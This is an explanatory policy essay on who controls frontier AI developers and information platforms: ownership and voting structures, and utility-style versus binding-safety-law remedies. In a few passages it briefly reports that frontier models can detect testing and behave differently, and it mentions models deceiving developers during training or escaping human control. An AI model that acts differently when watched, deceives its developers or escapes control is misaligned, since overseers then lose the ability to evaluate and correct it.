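# Private control of AI and information platforms: safety and democratic accountability

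## Who controls frontier AI and the channels of information

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. In late 2026 those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (owned by Alphabet), Meta and xAI (now part of the rocket company SpaceX). AI safety is the work of keeping these models from causing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them, for example to break into a network, or because they do things their developers neither intended nor foresaw.

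Several of these companies also run platforms, meaning services such as social networks, search engines and chatbots that select what information their users see. SpaceX owns the social network X, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Alphabet owns Google Search and YouTube. OpenAI's choices in training shape the single answer ChatGPT composes when someone asks about a candidate.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this kind of power "private governance". A company decides matters of public importance through its terms of service and technical choices, and the people affected can hardly negotiate. He does not treat size as wrong in itself, but argues that the danger is greatest where people need a service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the provider makes its decisions and have nowhere to appeal. In those cases, much depends on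 who makes the decisions and whether anybody can take that power away from them.

### Who has the final say

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Where every share carries one vote, as at Apple and Amazon (Michelotti, 2025, *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era*), founders who sell most of their shares eventually give up control. Dual-class shares let founders keep control because the company sells the public shares with one vote each and leaves the founders shares with more, often ten. A founder with ten-vote shares can outvote everyone else while owning just over one eleventh of the company, about 9.1%. That makes the founder a controlling owner, meaning a person or group with enough votes to overrule all other shareholders and replace the board.

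SpaceX is the clearest case. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, Class A shares carry one vote and Class B shares ten, and Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board. Elon Musk, the founder and chief executive, held 85.1% of the votes in May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The June listing probably reduced his share slightly. SpaceX sold $85.7 billion of shares at a price that valued it at about $1.77 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The new one-vote shares therefore made up roughly 5% of the company, and on their own could have lowered Musk's share of the votes by only a few percentage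 points.

The other shareholders cannot remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, because only a vote of the Class B shares can do so and he controls those votes (Fortune, 2026). In a letter of protest before the listing, investors pointed out that he could therefore be removed only with his own vote.

By Michelotti's figures, Mark Zuckerberg held over 60% of the votes at Meta in June 2025, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held over 50% at Alphabet. Page and Brin have to agree with each other, which is a weak check on their power. Against Zuckerberg's majority, activist shareholders tried for years to raise child safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

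Unequal voting rights are not unusual. The Ford family still has about 40% of the votes at Ford with less than 2% of the stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of all companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, dual-class technology listings have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. These figures measure returns to shareholders, not harm to anyone else.

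Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a form of company under Delaware law whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The duty to balance these interests lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does not specify when they must.

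Anthropic, which listed on November 19, 2026, therefore added two special shares, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). One gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the right to elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. The other carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. It belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders, who decide by majority how to vote it. If they cannot agree, Lichtenberg explains, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public's shares, and the share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

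No single person rules Anthropic, and on paper the trustees can replace most of the board and, through it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It is less certain that they could do so in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, interprets it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes. The same post reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Amodei could break a tie.

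Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that management must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. He called the reliance on five well-chosen trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's commercial company. It owned only 26% of the company when the two reorganised in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's stake of about 27%, but a special class of stock lets it appoint every director and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to give up its sole right to appoint directors. OpenAI also agreed that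 the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security, which goes well beyond the ordinary duty to balance the two. A safety committee of the Foundation may halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is an example of a power to stop, meaning legal authority to halt the training, release or operation of an AI system.

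The weakness in this arrangement is that the Foundation's board and the commercial board have mostly the same members. Critics complain in the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the commercial board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has followed the restructuring, adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but others can also remove them. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates ordinarily makes the final decision that a model is safe to release.

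OpenAI's board has tried to overrule its chief executive once, when the nonprofit's directors fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was reinstated four days after the firing. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The episode still suggests that a board's right to dismiss a chief executive gives it little control when employees and investors side with the executive.

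Some of these five companies also have financial ties to one another. Amazon and Google each hold non-voting shares in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, and SpaceX sells Anthropic computing power for $1.25 billion a month. An investor or supplier on that scale can press its views on Anthropic without having a vote.

### What accountability would require

Democratic accountability means that those with power must inform and answer to the public or its representatives, who can impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens broke the idea into three conditions, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies to AI. Outsiders must be able to observe what the powerful party does (information), a competent body must be able to make that party justify it (debate), and that body must be able to impose consequences if the justification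 is poor (judgment).

In Rost's assessment, medical devices that use AI meet all three criteria in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration reviews each device before sale and publishes summaries of its decisions, advisory committees question the evidence in public, and the agency can order a recall. The ratings are one analyst's, but the example illustrates what passing the test involves.

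The owner of a platform controls one of the means the public would use to hold that owner to account. The owner decides which outside researchers may see the platform's data, and could rank reports of an accident at the company's AI laboratory a little lower in people's feeds. Users cannot notice a post that never appeared. Rost also stresses that recent frontier models can detect that someone is testing them and behave differently, so even if an owner opens every file, inspectors may not learn how the models behave outside tests.

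Debate also suffers because an owner summoned by a parliamentary committee can skip the hearing, or attend it and then give millions of followers a different account on a service where the owner sets the rules for replies. The officials who would impose consequences need votes, and voters get some of their news from the feed, where the owner could promote the opponents of a troublesome legislator. Whether that would change many minds is an empirical question, and researchers have run a relevant experiment on X's feed.

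All of this describes what an owner could do. But users, advertisers and staff can leave, and Michelotti, a critic of these owners, acknowledges that public pressure has changed how technology companies behave.

### Why a company might skip a precaution worth taking

An external cost is harm that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and profit from it. The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou was thinking of factories, as The National recalled in a September 2026 article on AI regulation. The owner earned the profits while the neighbours breathed the smoke, so the cost to the owner was smaller than the cost to society.

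Numbers make the consequence easier to see. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The company can lose at most $10 billion, since it cannot pay out more than it has. The value of the precaution is the fall in probability times the loss that it averts:

- to society, 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion
- to the company, 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

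The precaution would return five times its cost to society but only half its cost to the company, so a company that considers only its own money would decline it. Such a company would pay for the precaution only if it stood to lose $20 billion or more.

The calculation comes out the same whoever owns the company. An owner with 40% of the shares bears 40% of the company's loss in an accident but also 40% of the cost of the precaution, and a widely held company with no controlling owner would have the same incentive to skip it. Control matters because it determines whether anyone inside the company can insist on the precaution anyway, so it can benefit safety. Anthropic's founders could spend the $200 million even if every outside investor objected, and the company warns buyers of its shares that it may make decisions against their financial interests.

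Even an owner willing to show restraint has competitors. Amodei has called for common safety standards and independent evaluators across the industry, and The National explains that common rules keep any one company from putting itself at a disadvantage by holding back alone. Mowshowitz finds the same limit in the prospectus: Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if its competitors do.

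The example overstates how much we know. An inspector could see and measure Pigou's smoke, but nobody can say with any confidence that a given safeguard reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. An owner who prefers not to pay for the safeguard can always choose the lower estimate.

### The argument in four links

Together, these claims form an argument that private control of frontier AI is dangerous. The owner would bear only part of the harm from an accident, and so has reason to skimp on safety. No one inside the company can overrule the owner. The owner can also influence what the public learns and does, which weakens outside pressure. And government cannot compel the owner to behave differently.

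The argument depends on every step. If government can compel the owner, it can order the precaution whatever the board thinks, and if a trust or safety committee can actually block a decision, the owner's private calculations matter less. SpaceX fits the description best because one man controls both the AI developer and the social network. When xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the images circulated on X. Founders also control both AI development and large platforms at Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI fit less well, at least while their trustees and directors are willing to use their powers.

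People who take the problem seriously disagree about the remedy. Some want to regulate these companies as utilities, the way governments treat private suppliers of electricity or water. Others would leave the structure of the industry alone and pass binding safety law. A third camp prefers that companies regulate themselves under independent audit, and a fourth trusts competition, lawsuits and free speech to do more good than a regulator would. Much of the quarrel comes down to five questions:

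1. Do companies neglect safety when no one can overrule the owner?
2. Can the owner of a platform steer what the public and its representatives decide?
3. Can a government enforce its rules against a company that owns both the AI and the platform?
4. Has utility regulation made other dangerous industries safer?
5. Would governments abuse the control that they gained?

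## The case for treating AI and platforms as public utilities

Utility regulation has the longest history of the four remedies. It governs who may provide an essential service privately, whom they must serve, what they may charge, how reliable the service must be and often which other businesses they may own. In seventeenth-century England, the common law required carriers to serve the public on fair terms because their customers depended on them. American states wrote the idea into statutes in the early twentieth century. In 1907, for example, Wisconsin gave its railroad commission authority over every company that supplied telephone service, heat, light, water or power.

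People who want to treat AI and platforms as public utilities argue that private companies with power over an essential service should have public duties. The law professor K. Sabeel Rahman would extend the label beyond physical networks such as pipes and wires. Under his test, a service qualifies if large providers have an advantage in supplying it, many other activities depend on it, and people who lose access to it become easy to exploit. De Streel (2026), in *EU Big Tech Laws*, presents this test alongside several narrower ones.

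In *AI as a Public Utility*, law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026) stresses that protecting consumers was only one purpose of public utility laws. Legislators also wanted to get networks built, keep them running, stop ruinous competition and prevent the owners from becoming an oligarchy. He quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", though a company can welcome that comparison without wanting to be regulated by a utility commission.

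### A service that one owner can switch off

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the best example of the dependence that worries advocates of public utility treatment. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Elon Musk for terminals, and Musk replied within hours that the service was on. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to communicate and to fly drones.

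That September, Musk refused a request to extend coverage to the waters off Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive that same September, and that soldiers lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

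Someone who thinks Musk was right about Crimea can still find it odd that the decision was his. SpaceX had not published rules on what Starlink would support, so Ukraine couldn't know in advance, and it had nowhere to appeal. But SpaceX also connected Ukraine faster than any government could have, without being legally required to.

An American utility commission might not have helped, since the customer was a foreign state. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, thinks the old utility model needs extending to cover such cases. In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, she argues that electricity, railways and telephones could also have become transnational businesses, but governments considered them essential to national security and kept them national. Governments did not do this with AI companies and digital platforms.

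Bryson proposes treaties that governments could join and leave. Members would share tax revenue from the companies and penalise those that break the rules, if necessary by boycott. No single state would have a veto, and decisions might need the support of governments representing 70% of the population covered. She wants the companies to help negotiate the rules, but she also wants to prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. She concedes that the plan is ambitious. It would also have to keep working if the United States, where most of these companies are based, left.

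### Tools for each layer

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) offer the most detailed plan for AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers: applications, models, cloud computing and chips. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that calls on a model, which runs on chips in a cloud data centre. When they wrote, Nvidia designed 80% to 95% of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, made the machines needed for the smallest chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two thirds of the cloud market, according to Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*.

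The oldest tool of public utility regulation is equal access, which requires a provider to serve anyone who asks and charge similar customers the same published price. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply this rule to cloud companies, to models that other businesses build on, and, while chips are scarce, to chipmakers. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* describes how Standard Oil secretly obtained lower freight rates than its competitors when railways had no such rule. A cloud company that trains its own models could similarly favour them by sending scarce chips to its own researchers first.

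Equal access is hard to police, though. A regulator has to examine individual decisions about price and service, and the businesses best placed to complain may be afraid of the company they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore consider structural separation the stronger tool where a company has a conflict of interest. Structural separation bars one company from owning two linked businesses, such as a network and the services that run on it, so inspectors only have to check whether the company owns the forbidden business. Narechania and Sitaraman would use it mainly to separate the cloud from the layers above it, so that computing power becomes a commodity that anyone can buy, like electricity.

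Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to leave a provider. Telephone companies had to connect calls to one another's customers and let people keep their numbers when they switched. The nearest equivalent for AI models would be a common interface, which would let a developer switch an app from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting it. Similar rules could help customers move between cloud providers. A more ambitious rule could require competitors to train a shared model together while each kept its data on its own machines. The company with the most users would then no longer be the only one to learn from those users' data.

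Then there are price rules. A commission typically lets a utility collect enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × capital invested)

If an AI company has $30 billion of operating costs, $20 billion of depreciation, $100 billion of invested capital and an allowed return of 8%, it may collect 30 + 20 + 8 = $58 billion a year. The commission sets prices that should yield that sum.

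This formula affects safety as well as customers' bills. The $200 million precaution in the earlier example was unprofitable for a company that had to fund it out of profit. Under price regulation, it becomes an operating cost that customers cover by paying about a third of one percent more, and the owner saves nothing by skipping it. But the formula also rewards a company for investing more capital than it needs, and the commission has to distinguish necessary costs from padding. The formula works only if customers cannot switch to a cheaper supplier that the commission does not regulate, which is roughly true of tap water but not of chatbots.

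A public option is a service run or funded by government that competes with private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman want one in the cloud layer, where it would give researchers affordable computing power and put some pressure on private prices. They warn that the government must build the service, because buying computing time from Amazon or Microsoft and handing it out would strengthen the companies it meant to discipline. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) sets a higher standard: everyone should be able to afford the service, the public should ultimately control its development, and what it produces should stay public permanently. A public model would give people an alternative to private models but would not make those models safer.

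Licensed entry goes furthest, because a company cannot operate without a licence. In October 2026, the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal released such a plan, the National AI Charter Act, which is a framework and not yet a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* adds that the government would hold a "kill switch". Most of the other utility tools do not include a power to stop.

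Charters could also directly limit the power of controlling owners. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures chartered turnpikes, canals, railways and banks as monopolies. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that, to prevent abuse, the legislatures restricted shareholders' voting rights in ways that favoured owners who were also customers. A modern charter could forbid shares that carry ten votes each on the same principle. Jayapal's framework instead requires board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. At SpaceX, where Musk's shares elect a majority of the directors, those three could raise objections but still be outvoted.

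### What splitting xAI from X would change

Jayapal's framework would keep chartered AI companies out of search and social media. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she says she does not want AI "baked into the core Internet platforms everyone uses". Under this rule, SpaceX could not own both X and xAI, the developer of Grok.

The rule's effect depends on how Congress words it. Until March 2025, X and xAI were separate companies, and Musk controlled both. A law that only stops one corporation from owning both would bring that arrangement back. A rule for railways had a similar gap. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred them from carrying goods they had produced or had an interest in, so that they would not favour their own coal over other people's. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry the coal of a company whose shares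 it owned. The rule would have to cover a person who controls both companies to make a difference at X. Jayapal's framework comes closer because it would ban shared executives on boards and cross-shareholdings, but Broadband Breakfast notes that it neither defines "AI company" nor explains how the limits apply to particular corporate structures.

If the rule did reach Musk and he sold X, the new owner would have no stake in Grok and no reason to play down reports of an accident at xAI. An independent X could have suspended Grok's account over the sexualised images, as it might have suspended any other account. If an equal-access rule also applied, X would have to offer its users' posts to every AI developer on the same terms or to none. A government that ordered xAI to withdraw a model would no longer confront the owner of a network its voters use, although Musk would keep his own account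 and its enormous following.

The sale would not change Grok itself. The model would be just as capable of helping someone break into a network and just as likely to do things xAI had not intended. Musk would still have the final say over its release, and people could still post its images elsewhere.

Separation could even weaken the financial motive for caution. Suppose a group worth $30 billion develops AI and owns a social network. In the earlier example, the precaution cost $200 million and cut the risk of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The group can lose at most $30 billion, so the precaution is worth 1% × $30 billion = $300 million to it, and it takes the precaution. Splitting the group into equal halves would leave the AI company with only $15 billion to lose. The precaution would then be worth $150 million to the company, which would decline it. (A parent company's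 liability for its subsidiary is often limited, so the real difference may be smaller.) Separation addresses the owner's influence over information, but safety requires an additional remedy.

X would also keep selling advertisements under a new owner, and some in this camp, including Rahman, see advertising as the worst problem. A platform that sells targeted advertising profits from watching its users closely, keeping them on the site and showing them whatever provokes them, and breaking up the company would not change that. These advocates would ban targeted advertising on any platform that has become essential infrastructure. They see the ban as similar to price control, since regulators have always told utilities how they may earn their money. Platforms could instead charge fees or show everyone the same advertisements, as newspapers did.

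Replacing Facebook's advertising revenue with a user fee could be less affordable than the average revenue per user suggests. In 2018 the company took in about $55 billion from 2.2 billion users, or $25 each, but users in the United States and Canada brought in more than $100 each. An advertising ban would also do nothing to stop an owner from tilting the feed towards a candidate for political reasons.

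### Europe's unannounced utility law

The European Union passed two laws for large platforms in 2022. The Digital Markets Act regulates how the largest of them treat competitors and business customers. The Digital Services Act deals with illegal content and risks to society. Neither law mentions public utilities, but de Streel, a professor of EU law at the University of Namur in Belgium, argues that together they are turning into utility regulation.

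His argument depends on a change in what utility law is for. The older kind accepted that one company would run the network, kept others out and controlled its prices. Since the late 1970s, governments have instead tried to open up the part of the network that competitors cannot duplicate, for instance by making a telephone company lease its lines to them. The Digital Markets Act follows this newer model. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets three tests:

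- a turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and business in at least three member states
- more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- user numbers above those thresholds in each of the past three years

The company can contest the result, as Microsoft did successfully for its search engine Bing, which is big but which few businesses need in order to reach customers. Gatekeepers face 22 obligations. For example, they may not rank their own products above competitors' and must let users remove pre-installed apps.

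De Streel then checks the two laws against four groups of rules that he finds in utility regulation generally. The laws do well on access. He finds only the beginning of universal service, the guarantee of an affordable basic version for everyone, in the requirement that very large platforms offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The Digital Services Act addresses risk by requiring those platforms to assess and reduce dangers to society every year, under legal powers that belong with binding safety law. The two laws contain almost no rules on market structure. Neither separates businesses, except that the Commission may resort to separation when a gatekeeper systematically breaks the rules.

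This makes a good case that Europe has borrowed from utility law, but a weaker case that it has found an answer to private control of AI. The seven gatekeepers on de Streel's list run 23 regulated services, including Google Search, Facebook and TikTok. The list has no chatbots and omits X. The access rules therefore don't cover SpaceX, where one man controls both a frontier AI developer and a social network. They do cover Meta, which has five services on the list, but they don't change Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes.

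### Do platforms resemble utilities?

Critics have doubted the comparison from the start. Adam Thierer argued against it in 2012 for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. He said that people can live without social networks but not without water, and that newcomers had already displaced leading networks, as Facebook displaced MySpace. Utility regulation, he argued, would protect whichever company was dominant at the time. According to de Streel's summary, the law professors Christopher Yoo and Giovanna Massarotto similarly argue that regulators who assume monopoly is inevitable may write rules that make it so.

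Yoo has also found that equal-access duties work only with a standardised product, simple connections, stable technology, a network that is already complete and predictable demand. Electricity meets all of these conditions, and computing power rented by the hour meets some. Frontier models meet hardly any, because they differ in what they can do and developers replace them every few months, though connecting to one is fairly simple.

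Sitaraman replies that legislators and judges never had a checklist for deciding what counts as a utility. They reasoned by analogy, and at various times applied utility principles to blacksmiths, wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and insurers. That is fair as history, but a category broad enough to include both blacksmiths and the telephone network gives little guidance on whether AI and platforms belong in it. Even Tech Policy Press, which favours treating them as utilities, concedes that no one has successfully applied utility law to a new industry in decades.

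The comparison with utilities is also harder to apply to social networks, because they choose what to show, whereas a telephone company passes on every call. American appeals courts have disagreed about whether a state may treat the large networks as common carriers, the legal term for businesses that must serve everyone. In 2024 the Supreme Court considered the cases and relied on the constitutional protection of free speech, without adopting the common carrier theory. The comparison therefore looks strongest for the cloud, where customers buy capacity and nobody edits what they run on it, and weakest for feeds and chatbots, the services through which an owner could influence voters.

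### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economists who define public utilities narrowly would reserve utility regulation for natural monopolies, which are markets that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Narechania argues that machine learning is a natural monopoly. Developing a model requires a large upfront investment, while serving each additional customer costs comparatively little, and a company with more users collects more data with which to improve its model.

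The natural monopoly argument is stronger when development costs are high relative to the number of users, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose developing a model costs $6 billion a year and serving each user costs $20 a year. With 300 million users, a single company spends $40 per user, half of it on development. Three equal competitors, each developing its own model, spend $80 per user, so competition doubles the cost. With three billion users, the single company spends $22 per user and the three competitors spend $26, so competition adds only about 18%. Whether AI is a natural monopoly therefore depends on whether development costs grow as fast as the number of paying customers, and so far both have risen steeply.

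The rankings of late 2026 suggest competition rather than monopoly, and a customer dissatisfied with one leading AI company has good alternatives. On October 28, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, entered in third place on November 18. On coding agent tasks, it did about as well as Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task. The best Chinese models, which anyone can download, are some months behind.

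Sitaraman's definition does not require a monopoly, however. It also includes markets that a few companies can serve efficiently, and companies whose existing customers are locked in. Competing model developers also depend on a much smaller group of companies. Anthropic relies on two of its competitors, SpaceX for computing power and Google for investment. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that free, downloadable models do not remove this dependence, since most businesses that use them still have to rent chips. On the evidence, the natural monopoly claim currently fails for frontier models. It is much more plausible for advanced chipmaking, and the large cloud providers are an oligopoly.

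A close race may not be good for safety, because companies that can lose first place within weeks have little room to slow down and wait for one another. Older utility law dealt with destructive competition by limiting the number of companies. Most of the tools that Narechania and Sitaraman recommend are meant to do the opposite. Equal access, interoperability and cheap public computing would all help more developers reach the frontier, and every newcomer adds pressure to hurry and another laboratory where something can go wrong. Licensing would slow the race but entrench the companies already in it. Calling AI a utility does not settle this trade-off, so people who favour utility regulation have to decide whether they fear a few owners with too much power more than many developers with too little time.

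### Rules for prices and access, and a catastrophic risk

The most important objection for AI safety is that utility law addresses the wrong problem. It keeps prices fair and service reliable, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous when it is cheap and available to everyone, and universal access could increase the danger.

Advocates acknowledge that AI can be dangerous. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* opens with OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A duty to serve everyone would still allow a model developer to refuse dangerous requests, just as carriers could traditionally turn away customers who would damage the service or harm other people. The regulator would have to watch for abuse of that exception, because a developer could call a competitor unsafe as a pretext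 for refusing it service.

Utility law also addresses safety. De Streel's fourth group of rules covers security and continuity of service, and the safety records of electricity, nuclear power, water and aviation offer a way to test the idea. But an AI emergency might require nearly the opposite of continuity. A grid operator wants to keep the power on during a crisis, while the operator of a model that has begun breaking into other people's computers needs to turn it off.

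Narechania and Sitaraman more usefully observe that regulators can use a map of the industry to see where to intervene. Training a large model takes many chips, and a few cloud companies rent out most of them. Lawmakers could push those companies to screen customers by making them liable for what their customers do, or could require a licence to use the most powerful systems. The professors acknowledge that such measures might raise barriers to entry. They also say their subject is market concentration, not AI governance as a whole, so it would be unfair to fault them for lacking a theory of catastrophic risk.

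Jayapal has to look beyond utility law to address catastrophic risk. She takes her charter, oversight and structural separation from banking, and federal testing before release from the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. Her framework would ban models that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction. Without the separation rules and board seats, it would be close to what supporters of binding safety law want. The utility tradition contributes the licence, which government can withdraw. But it offers no method for deciding whether a model should get one, comparable to the formula regulators use to set electricity prices.

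The US government has already exercised something like licensing power over AI models without a licensing law. In June 2026 Anthropic had to cut customers off from its latest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. They call the habit of stretching laws meant for other industries "regulatory debt", and want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, competition and data protection. Such an agency would at least have to work under a statute. It would also need staff who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and Congress would have to specify what they should look for.

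## The case for binding safety law

Supporters of binding safety law would let Elon Musk keep his shareholder votes, his chatbot and his social network, but would restrict what he can do with them. Airlines and drug companies have private owners too, and those owners cannot decide alone that an aircraft or a medicine is safe enough to use. Supporters argue that government has to set safety duties that apply whatever the owner prefers, and give someone outside the company the power to stop a system that is too dangerous.

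An opinion piece in Common Dreams bases the case for a government power to halt AI development on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Governments grant that privilege on the assumption that insurance, bonds or compensation funds can pay for the harm a company does. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe, so the piece argues that government has to act beforehand, through licensing, independent testing and the authority to halt. It also argues against counting on voluntary pauses, because stopping would be very expensive for a company with large fixed commitments. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, and about 80% of that, more than $400 billion, is under contracts it cannot cancel even if it stops training models.

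### Whom the law should cover

Lawmakers have usually aimed AI rules either at uses, such as screening job applicants, or at models above some technical threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that both targets are wrong for frontier AI. (Dean Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.) Rules on uses discourage businesses from adopting AI by burdening them with paperwork, and they do little about a model that deceives its own developer during training.

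SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, is an example of a law aimed at models. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and would have required their developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Critics had pointed out that computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover quite ordinary models. The bill's sponsors added a minimum training cost of $100 million, but the training threshold still did not distinguish between systems built on the same model. Such systems can pose very different risks, because what an AI system can do increasingly depends on the software around the model and on how much computing power it uses while running.

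Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models, such as companies that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their products change too fast for rules about each one. Only five to ten American companies would qualify. Their regulator could also examine dangers that don't come from a model itself, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

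This approach helps with the problem of private control because it puts the duty on the organisation that the owner runs. It is also harder to evade. The American laws described below add a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, so Musk could not take xAI below the revenue threshold by moving it into a small subsidiary of SpaceX.

The weakness of regulating only large companies is that small ones can be dangerous too. In *California SB 53* (2025), the law that followed the veto, lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might need further legislation. The choice of measure also matters, because a laboratory with billions in investment and nothing yet to sell would be covered by a spending threshold but not by a revenue threshold. The American state laws use revenue and also keep the 10^26 threshold for models, so they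 only partly match what Ball and Ramakrishnan want.

### What existing laws require

Six statutes contain most of the binding safety law for AI and information platforms in Europe and the United States. Four are in force, and the other two, from New York and Illinois, take effect on January 1, 2027. The main duties in the Illinois statute begin a year later.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must disclose | Who can inspect | Who can stop a system | Maximum fine |
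|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties above 10^25 training operations | Technical documents and serious incidents to regulators; a public summary of training data | European Commission, or experts it appoints | Commission, within the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online services, with the strictest duties for platforms and search engines above 45 million monthly EU users | Yearly risk assessments and audit reports; data for approved researchers | Commission and yearly outside auditors | A national court, temporarily, when a breach threatens lives or safety | 6% of worldwide turnover |
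| UK Online Safety Act | Search services and services where users share content, if they have links to the UK | Written risk assessments, available to the regulator | Ofcom, the communications regulator | A court, at Ofcom's request | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, a report on each new model, critical incidents | No outside inspector | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
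| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Much the same, with incidents due in 72 hours | A new state office receives reports and can write rules | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | The same as New York, plus audit findings | A yearly outside auditor, from 2028 | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |

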